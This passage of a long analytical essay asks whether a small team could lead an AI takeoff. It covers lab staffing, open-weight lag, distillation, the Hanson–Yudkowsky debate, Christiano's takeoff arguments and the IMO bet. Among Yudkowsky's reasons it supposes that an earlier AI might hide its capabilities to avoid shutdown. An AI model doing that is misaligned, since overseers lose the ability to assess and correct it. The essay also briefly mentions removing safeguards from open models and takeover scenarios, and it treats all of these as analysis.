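Small groups have made many of the important discoveries in AI. The transformer, which had eight authors, used attention, a way for a network to focus on the relevant parts of its input that three researchers had introduced for translation in 2014. It also used Adam, a method for adjusting a network during training (two authors), residual connections (four) and layer normalisation (three). One person co-wrote two of these papers, so 19 people are credited with the transformer and four of its main ingredients. That is few enough for a small team, but they worked in several places and depended on one another's publications.

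But having the idea first did not make any of these groups dominant. The AlexNet team formed a company, which Google bought within months of the team's success in the 2012 image-recognition contest. The transformer came from researchers who worked at Google or were connected with it, but OpenAI made the best-known use of the design.

Turning such ideas into a leading model takes many more people, partly because large systems fail in ways that small ones don't. Suppose each chip breaks down once every five years on average. A machine with eight chips runs for about seven months between failures. A cluster of 2,048, the number DeepSeek used for V3, has a failure roughly every 21 hours, and one with 100,000 chips has about 55 a day. Engineers have to build software that detects each failure and continues training without losing much work. Others collect text, check it for errors, test the model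 and keep it running for customers.

The staff numbers reflect this:

| Company | Earlier staff | Staff in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not given | 4,500 in March, with a reported plan for 8,000 by the end of the year |
| Anthropic | About 940 at the end of 2024 | About 5,300 at the end of September |
| DeepSeek | A core team of about 150 in early 2025 | More than 300 by the release of its V4 model |

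Two unnamed people gave the OpenAI figures to the *Financial Times*, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Anthropic gave its own figures when it applied to sell shares to the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The DeepSeek figures come from Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*, which relies on another Chinese outlet for the second. All of these companies employ people who do no research, and OpenAI plans to hire for sales as well as engineering.

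DeepSeek is the best evidence that a leading lab needs fewer people than the American companies employ. A core team of about 150 produced R1, which performed almost as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. The team was still six times as large as the one in Yudkowsky's first plan, which had a couple of dozen people, and it used a hedge fund's chips and ideas that other companies had published.

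In June 2026 DeepSeek announced that it wanted to at least double every department. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) notes that it was also recruiting people to build data centres. In September it advertised about 150 more engineering jobs, none of them in research. Cui Tianyi, who leads the team that was hiring, explained that computing becomes vastly more complex as data, machines, training tasks and users increase. This suggests that DeepSeek needs the extra people mainly to run its systems at scale. It doesn't show whether a small group could still come up with the key idea.

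The companies have also needed a lot of outside money. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, and in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) it said it needed computing power, distribution and capital. DeepSeek was raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) that June, and Perfil's *DeepSeek planea duplicar el tamaño de todos sus departamentos tras nueva financiación* puts the founder's contribution at about 20 billion yuan. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It still held most of that money, so the total greatly overstates what its models had cost by then. Its future obligations are much larger: Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists $900.9 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing, or about $170 million per employee.

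Bostrom pointed out that a large staff can still answer to very few people. Anthropic's seven founders, for example, jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. But with the methods that have worked so far, the few people in charge have needed thousands of others. Some start-ups are looking for methods that need fewer people and chips, and Byrnes's estimate of at most 30 person-years is for a different kind of AI.

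### Can AI workers replace the staff?

AI may now be able to do much of that work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were running at once on its main internal platform. That is nearly six for every employee. If that many ran without a break, they would work as many hours a week as 126,000 people working 40 hours each. But an hour of an agent's work is not always worth an hour of a person's, and some agents may be repeating or checking others' work.

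In a July 2026 project, a single engineer with such help directed the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, so the port averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day. A programmer who finished 100 lines a day would need more than 20 years.

Porting a program suits agents unusually well because the original shows what the new version should do, and the agents can run tests to see whether it does. Someone looking for a better learning algorithm has no finished example to copy. The project is therefore better evidence of how well agents can develop software than of how well they can discover new algorithms.

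Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company did not define a "contribution" or say how much of the code went into use without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledged that outsiders had not verified several of its internal measurements. The increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in progress, since research also depends on choosing good ideas and waiting for experiments to finish.

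Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold while its use of agents increased, so agents have not yet led it to manage with fewer people. But a growing company may hire because its employees have become more productive, and its headcount doesn't show how few people it could manage with.

If AI agents keep improving, they could weaken Hanson's argument for large teams even if he is right that progress requires thousands of small insights, because agents could supply many of them. Ten people with one important idea might then be able to do the testing, data work and engineering that now takes hundreds.

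A small team would have to pay for its agents, however. Anthropic calculates what its internal use of Claude would cost at customer prices. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, this figure first exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding payment in shares, in April 2026. It rose more than 250-fold between January and September, equivalent to doubling every month. Anthropic's true cost is presumably lower, but an outside team would have to pay close to the customer price.

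Suppose, for illustration, that an agent costs $5 an hour to run. Running 30,000 agents around the clock for a year would cost about $1.3 billion, while a team with $1 million could run about 23. The team would get far more help than if it spent the same money on salaries, but a rival running 30,000 agents would have over a thousand times as many.

Agents that do AI research also need chips for their experiments. If each of 30,000 agents had an eight-chip machine like the one behind the transformer paper, the company would need 240,000 chips, in addition to those running the agents. Hanson argued in 2011 that innovation is limited mainly by having good ideas and trying them out in the right places, and that faster computers alone had done little to change this. Yudkowsky replied that those computers had been running spreadsheets, not anything like a human mind. Agents make his reply stronger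 now, but every idea they produce still has to be tried out, and a team with few chips can try only a few of them.

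## How long does a lead last before others match it?

A small team that found an important idea would also have to stay ahead of everyone who wanted to copy it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in December 2008. Hanson expected a leading AI's gains to spread, while Yudkowsky expected them to stay inside the project that made them, because he thought it would be very hard for AIs of different designs to share what they had learned.

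### Can AIs trade what they know?

Yudkowsky started from the AI research of the time, in which almost every project had its own design. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of past games, but could not buy a ready-made understanding of chess and add it to the program. It was easier to let the new program learn from the games from scratch.

Yudkowsky thought that even AIs with identical code would have trouble sharing ideas. Suppose two of them each see an apple for the first time, form their own concept of it, and build further ideas on that concept. Their thoughts would then effectively be in different languages. They could work out a common vocabulary by looking at the same objects, but they would need a special language to exchange anything complicated. AIs with different designs would find this harder still. He allowed an exception for a family of similar AIs whose makers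 designed them to share.

Yudkowsky saw the same problem with trading improvements to code. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI built differently. To use a rival's discovery, an AI would have to understand why it worked, which requires understanding AI theory. But an AI that understood AI theory could already be improving itself, so the takeoff would probably have begun before there was much trade. Yudkowsky added that even if AIs traded with one another, people would gain little, because nobody can install better code in a human brain.

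Hanson replied that most new technologies appear in many forms and then settle on one. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. People gradually learn what works best, and then benefit from using what everyone else uses. He thought AI looked varied because researchers with grand visions like to start afresh, while companies that sell software try much harder to follow common standards. Shared standards also make leaks more useful, since a competitor can apply what it learns without redesigning everything.

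Hanson was right that designs would converge. Most leading AI systems now use the transformer, so a better version of it can help with text, images and speech, whoever discovers it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Hanson won the arguments about both code and learned content. It points out that engineers can adapt a trained language model to handle images, and can average the parameters of two related image generators to get a working mixture of both.

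Some readers of that essay disagreed about learned content. Averaging two models usually works only when both began as copies of one partly trained model. Language models that two companies trained separately store the same fact in different sets of numbers, so averaging those numbers would be useless. Nobody has a general method for transferring one thing a model has learned to an unrelated model. Companies usually train a new model from scratch instead of reusing what the old one contained. Yudkowsky's example of the apple has therefore held up fairly well.

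Whether AIs can trade directly has mattered much less than he expected, because people have found other ways to spread AI. Engineers carry ideas from one project to another. Language models all use human languages, so one can learn from another's written answers. Anyone with a copy of a whole model can run it without translating any of its contents. But each of these methods takes people at least hours, and often months. If a takeoff lasted only a few hours, human engineers would be too slow to copy anything, and direct trade between AIs would matter again.

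### How long have leaders stayed ahead?

Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead. They kept it for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days.

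Companies have kept their leads for longer than these figures suggest, because a company ends its own model's lead whenever it releases a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error.

The seven-week figure mostly reflects competition among a few very large companies. The six longest leads all belonged to models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight models are a better guide to when everyone else catches up, because anyone can download and run them.

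Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the best closed one between January and late May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up with an older leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the scores. The average lag is six months if the open model must have a higher score outright.

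Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the stricter test works. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. That would have been the highest score in the world in early November 2025, when GPT-5 Pro led with 150.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 153.5 on 18 November, so Kimi K2.6 came out five months too late to lead.

On the generous test, the average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so open models had not become faster at catching up. The lag also varied widely between models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a test of machine-learning programming, finds that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. The lag between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 was only four months.

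A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, about the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By June, the best closed model had reached 60.

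### Do the tests flatter followers?

Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public benchmark, or accidentally include the benchmark's questions in the training data. Either raises the model's score by more than its general ability. Both are less likely when the questions are secret.

*How far behind are open models* (2026) compares how far open models lag behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. For each benchmark, it sets target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long an open model took to reach each target after the first closed model did. The current lag is roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. It was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since on both kinds of benchmark.

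The private tests may exaggerate the gap. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI has also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the comparison treats as private. This could have helped its closed models reach the targets sooner. However, the comparison suggests that the gap is probably larger in real work than on private tests, because the big closed developers have more customers and learn from how those customers use their models.

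*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) is more positive about recent open models. It says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that its successors GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that have earned Anthropic most of its revenue. An open model can be useful long before it is the best available, and may be good enough for customers who care about cost.

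Cybersecurity tests give some idea of how quickly dangerous AI abilities spread. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could manage to ones that need more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

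AISI gives less weight to the network attacks because it has fewer of them, and its simulated networks have no active defenders. A later result suggests the gap has not kept shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, using different tests. In September, open models were also about seven months behind at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs, a skill developers have had less reason to train for.

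An individual can't run the largest open models at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that similar performance reaches a single consumer graphics card within a year on several measures, including two sets of exam-style questions, the Artificial Analysis index and a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The true lag may be longer, because the estimate is over a year old and the exam questions are public.

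| Test | Models catching up | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Nine public benchmarks, 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Eight private benchmarks, 2026 | Best open-weight models | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |
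| UK cyber tests, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 | AISI |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| General measures, August 2025 | Models that fit on one consumer graphics card | Up to 12 | Epoch AI |

### How the advances spread

Leading companies have become more secretive, but followers can sometimes match their advances with very little published information. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because a breakthrough shows other developers that something is possible and worth serious effort.

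Copying still takes time and money. Even a company that learned all of a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the rival kept improving. Two of the Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy another company's methods. Large companies also read what smaller ones publish.

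Researchers who change jobs take with them a lot of knowledge that never appears in papers, including what failed. Some have left large American companies for smaller ones, such as Mistral AI in France. But the largest companies also attract researchers, partly because they pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

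A team of ten has fewer people who could leave. But if all of them understand the central idea, as Yudkowsky wanted, any one of them could take it to a competitor.

**Open weights.** When a company publishes a model's parameters, everybody else immediately gets everything the model has learned, and the company can't take it back. AISI explains that users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run the model where nobody can monitor it. In an October 2026 test, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates. This cost about $1,000 per release, which a very small group could afford.

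Others can catch up this way only if companies keep giving their models away. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but when Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, it kept the parameters private. The Chinese company Baidu made the opposite change, releasing an open model after seeing DeepSeek's success with R1.

Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, which transfers knowledge that the two can't exchange directly. The new model still has to learn from examples, but Epoch AI notes that distilling R1 takes only around four billion tokens (word-pieces). Results get worse as the new model gets smaller. On problems from an American school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

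Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from Claude. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. That would be enough to improve a model noticeably, but the figure doesn't show how much of any company's success came from Claude. Models also need to practise on difficult tasks to become good at reasoning, so a follower has to do some of this training itself.

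Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how companies with little computing power might keep up, though it admits the evidence is patchy. It guesses that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold without eliminating it. For example, if distillation cut the compute a follower needed to a third, a tenfold disadvantage would be equivalent to one of about 3.3-fold.

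A stolen model would give a follower the same benefits as an open one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The main obstacles are getting past the owner's security and then finding enough chips to run the model. If a human-level mind fitted on a desktop computer, a thief could carry it out on a portable drive and would already have the hardware to run it.

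A small team working in secret could block most of these channels by publishing no papers, releasing no model parameters and selling no access that rivals could use to distil its model. The short lags between commercial models are therefore weak evidence about how long such a team could stay ahead. But the team would have no revenue from customers and none of the outside testing and improvement that open developers receive.

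Secrecy would also not stop other people from having the same idea. In 2008 Hanson pointed out that the gap between the best competitor and the second best tends to shrink as the number of competitors grows. As an illustration, if n projects each succeeded at a random moment in the same ten-year period, without copying one another, the first would lead the second by an average of 10/(n + 1) years. The average lead would be two and a half years with three projects, six months with 19, and just over a month with 99. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson but added that competitors with very different designs would be further apart. He also expected projects to share less if they thought of AI as a race for one enormous prize.

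### What companies hold back

The measured lags apply only to models that outsiders can test. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower matches it four months after the release, the real lag is seven months. By then, the company may also have a better model that nobody outside has seen.

Some people could use Claude Mythos Preview long before others. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix bugs, ahead of its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found them, but it suggests that a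 few months of early access can be very useful.

According to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, another closed model from that April, made some of the largest advances in cyber ability since its testing began in 2023. GLM-5.2, released two months later, did not match them. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its measured lag of four to seven months doesn't predict how long open models will take to catch up with the April advances.

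In September OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, saying it would limit the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers, Axios reported. Restrictions like these make distillation harder, because followers can't get the restricted answers to train on. They also let a company use its best model to speed up its own research before anybody else has it. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that this gave the leaders a noticeable advantage at most, but expected it to become more important within a few years.

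### Who catches up quickly?

Nearly all the quick followers are well-funded companies, though they have less money than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. MiniMax and Zhipu AI could still each train models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give a rough idea of what it costs to follow a leader. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 about 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. At the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, the final training runs would have cost about $10 million and $7 million. Experiments and salaries would add a great deal to that.

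A small team can now use an open model that is perhaps six months or a year behind the best, but so can governments, large companies and thousands of other small teams.

AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it, even though little information about it was public. AlphaFold 2 needed much less computation to train than a leading language model, so a university group could try to reproduce it. Other small groups could likewise try to reproduce any discovery that a small team could exploit with modest hardware.

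## How did the rival gradual forecasts fare?

Some predictions by critics of the small-team forecast also failed. Hanson expected AI to speed up the whole economy together, and he backed two approaches to AI that have since fallen far behind. Paul Christiano, who later argued for the gradual view, lost a public bet with Yudkowsky.

### Emulations and Cyc

Hanson thought that whole brain emulations (scanned human brains running on computers) were slightly more likely than human-designed AI to arrive first, and he later wrote a book about a society of emulations. Yudkowsky expected AI first. In 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judged that AI was well on its way while emulations were as distant as in 2008. It counted this as only a small point for Yudkowsky because both men had been very unsure about dates.

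In 2008 Hanson also praised Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. He expected that if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's contents and translate them into their own formats. Developers of the leading systems have not needed to do this, because language models learn from ordinary text. By 2023 the company behind Cyc claimed 25 million hand-coded statements and still had customers, some of whom presumably valued being able to check its reasoning.

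Yudkowsky had proposed testing programs like Cyc by replacing every English name in them with a meaningless symbol and seeing what they could still do. A chess program would play as well as before. He thought Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but little more. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might contain too little information, or store it in the wrong form.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

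*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, also scores the two men's other predictions. To avoid picking out anyone's best or worst remarks, 1a3orn used a single collection of about 700 pages, covering 2008 to 2013. The essay includes only predictions that later years had provided strong evidence for or against, and mostly ones the speaker had made more than once. For each, 1a3orn asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

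| Prediction, worded so that Yudkowsky agrees | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI will arrive before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project will not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little compared with the right architecture | Too unclear to call |
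| Simple architectures will work across many subjects | Yudkowsky probably never predicted this in the debate |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, though weighing the topics differently could make it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Hanson had relied on economic ideas that had already yielded successful predictions, such as the tendency of new technologies to settle on common standards. Yudkowsky had based his expectations about computing power on his own reading of human evolution.

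The score depends on how the predictions are divided. The two about sharing are nearly the same, and counting them as one would leave Hanson and Yudkowsky tied at two each.

Several readers disputed the verdicts. One argued that 1a3orn had misread Yudkowsky on improvements. A better version of the transformer helps everybody who uses it, but Yudkowsky may have meant the improvements an AI makes to its own way of thinking. In current systems these would be changes to one network's parameters, which are almost useless to a different network.

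Another reader said the essay judged Hanson too leniently, because his praise for Cyc suggested that he expected every skill to need its own careful engineering. A simple program that learned many skills from raw text should therefore have surprised him. 1a3orn agreed that this could easily be another point for Yudkowsky, but thought both men had been too vague for anyone to score it.

A third reader wanted to postpone most verdicts and thought only two things were already clear: Yudkowsky had done better on AI arriving soon and on a single design handling many subjects, while Hanson had done better on the importance of computing power, on huge investment, and on large projects that sell their products to the world. This is probably the fairest summary, and the small-team forecast depends much more on the points where Hanson did well.

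### What Yudkowsky changed his mind about

Yudkowsky thinks developments since the debate have counted against Hanson. He has said that Hanson did not expect anything like GPT-3 to exist, and that such systems "were built with less architectural complexity and generalized more" than Yudkowsky himself had argued. He remembered telling Hanson that people can design cars without a special part of the brain for it. 1a3orn searched the debate for this argument and could not find it. Yudkowsky did say there that an AI able to match people at biology research could also learn many other jobs, but that claim is about the range of its abilities, not the simplicity of its design.

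In 2021 he drew a further conclusion that fits less well with his old forecast. More computing power had improved AI a great deal without recursive self-improvement. He could now imagine developers scaling a system up to human level or somewhat beyond, and AI staying there for a while before a foom began. In 2008 he had said that programmers should not be able to push a mind smoothly past human level without an explosion. He still expected the explosion, but he now allowed for a period before it in which large companies would have the advantage because of their larger computers.

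### Christiano's version

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a fast takeoff, which he defined as a breakthrough within a small group, with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. This definition combines speed and location, which Hanson had treated as separate questions.

Christiano thought continuous progress more likely because a slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself. He expected that before anyone had an incredibly powerful AI, somebody would have a very powerful one, which would already transform the economy and the balance of military power. The final step would then give its inventor a much smaller advantage.

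AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people are generally vague about what counts as a takeoff. Christiano proposed a test, predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and within some eight-year period before it first doubled within two years.

Even this "slow" takeoff would require much faster growth than today's. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in eight years takes 9% a year, and doubling in four takes 19%. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the dispute, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

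Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was still the difference between chimpanzees and humans, where a modest change to the brain had enormous effects. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for anything that makes their products more useful. The 2022 essay compares the chimpanzees to a company that has brilliant products but has forgotten to hire salespeople. Such a company could greatly increase its sales by hiring some, but few companies make that mistake.

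Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not been selecting early humans for science either. The same brains that helped them chip stone axes and outwit one another were also good enough to build nuclear reactors. He took this as proof that some fairly small changes bring ability in a vast range of tasks at once, and he thought AI researchers might come across one.

### Why would nobody have done it already?

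Christiano also argued that investors would fund each big opportunity in AI before the next one appeared, so no small group should get far ahead of everyone else. If a project could raise some sum to build an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone should have found it worthwhile to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, and earn enormous profits in those six months.

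Yudkowsky gave several reasons why investors might leave such a gap:

- An almost finished invention can be nearly worthless. A car that can drive itself in 99% of situations still needs a driver, and nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.
- Governments may not allow people to use the earlier AI. It could be able to drive cars or design vaccines for years before regulators approved the results.
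- The earlier AI might hide what it can do, if it expected people to shut it down.
- Investors are often slow. In September 2021 share prices fell over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, which Yudkowsky had been reading about for weeks. Anyone can trade shares, while very few organisations can build advanced AI, so he expected even less foresight there.

The Evergrande example is weaker than it sounds. Christiano noted that the market had already drifted down 2.5% over the two weeks before the latest 1.5% fall, so some investors may have seen the trouble coming.

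The board game Go was a better example for Yudkowsky. Go programs had been improving steadily for decades when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Christiano at first estimated that DeepMind's later program, AlphaZero, was about five years ahead of the trend, but raised this to about ten after going through the figures during the exchange. He attributed the jump to the fact that hardly anyone had been paying for better Go programs. He expected jumps like this to become much rarer as a technology grew into an industry.

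Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were a sudden advance, and he thought an advance that extreme was about the most that was plausible for AI. But he estimated that the country that built them accounted for around 35% of the world's spending on munitions. The bomb is therefore a precedent for a sudden advance by a rich government, and gives little support to the forecast that a small team with few resources could make one.

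Christiano's argument works best for methods that investors already believe in. It applies much less well to an idea that looks unpromising until it suddenly works, because nobody will have funded the intermediate versions.

### The Olympiad bet

The two men struggled to find a test that would separate their views. Yudkowsky also expected many trends to stay smooth until shortly before the end. They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six difficult problems.

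Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. Yudkowsky would win if an AI earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and meet the time limits and other conditions of an existing challenge for AI systems. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

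Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky gave a 16% probability that an AI would win gold, and Christiano gave 8%. If one did, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, since log<sub>2</sub>(0.16/0.08) = 1. If none did, Christiano would gain log<sub>2</sub>(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. A reader who had trusted them equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano in the first case, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky in the second. Christiano added that it would be reasonable to adjust by less, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

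In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced a result equivalent to a silver medal. A commenter on *AI achieves silver medal standard* noted that its systems took up to three days on some problems, far longer than human contestants get. Christiano had said in advance that a silver would not surprise him. A year later, both OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level.

There was some confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano had used the same date early in their conversation, as he explained on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. When defining the bet, he used the existing challenge's definition and required the AI to exist before the contest, and Yudkowsky didn't clarify further. Under the market's rules, it would resolve to "yes"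 if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to a comment below the original bet, it resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation.

Christiano had also said he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. These are large changes for a single contest, though each roughly doubles the odds, which is how much one bit of evidence should change them.

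But he did not think the result would show much about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem-proving programs. The result also doesn't support the small-team forecast, since two of the richest AI developers in the world won gold within days of each other. That is closer to what Hanson would have expected than to a lone breakthrough.

### Which gradual predictions have come true?

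Christiano's prediction of heavy investment has done best. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he imagined this reaching trillions before AI could transform the world. Yudkowsky said the whole picture sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own view. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, and most of it is not research, but spending has clearly moved in the direction Christiano predicted.

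Christiano also expected developers to earn a lot from weaker AI before anyone built the most powerful kind. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's sales had reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year. Much of this revenue comes from programming. Christiano had predicted a series of "crappy" programming assistants, each slightly better than the last, that would eventually make programmers much faster. Anthropic's unverified claim that its model writes most of the company's code fits that prediction well.

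The evidence on capabilities is more mixed. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the top score on its Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years, without a sudden leap. Individual abilities have been less predictable. For example, cyber ability jumped with two models in April 2026.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of disagreement. In the 2022 essay's illustration, an AI's intelligence triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when its IQ goes from 5 to 15, but the same tripling from 66 to 200 changes everything. Similarly, GPT-3 roughly continued an existing trend in how well programs predicted text, but the writer Gwern Branwen argued that nobody could have told from the trend when such programs would become useful. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict steady growth in revenue, jobs or any other measure Yudkowsky chose. So far, revenue has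 grown extremely fast, but over several years and in many companies.

Nobody can yet test Christiano's main prediction, about world output. By October 2026 output had not come close to doubling in four years, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected it to by then. A comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records a milder bet that Christiano offered, at a 25% chance, on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. That would increase output by at least 46%, compared with the 100% required for his four-year doubling.

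Christiano could still be wrong about growth despite the heavy investment in AI. *AI 2027* describes a huge industry before the takeoff, but a takeoff that lasts less than a year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone, because regulation and slow adoption would limit the effects of any earlier AI. Ordinary growth in 2026 is compatible with both men's forecasts. The evidence would favour Christiano only if AI began to raise growth well above its usual rate, and Yudkowsky only if a takeoff began before that happened.

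## Could AI that improves AI run away on fixed hardware?

A takeoff lasting less than a year would probably need AI to greatly speed up AI research. A small team would also need that speedup to happen on the computers it already has, because it can't build data centres while its AI improves. Researchers call accelerating progress driven by better software on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion.

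### Fizzle or explode

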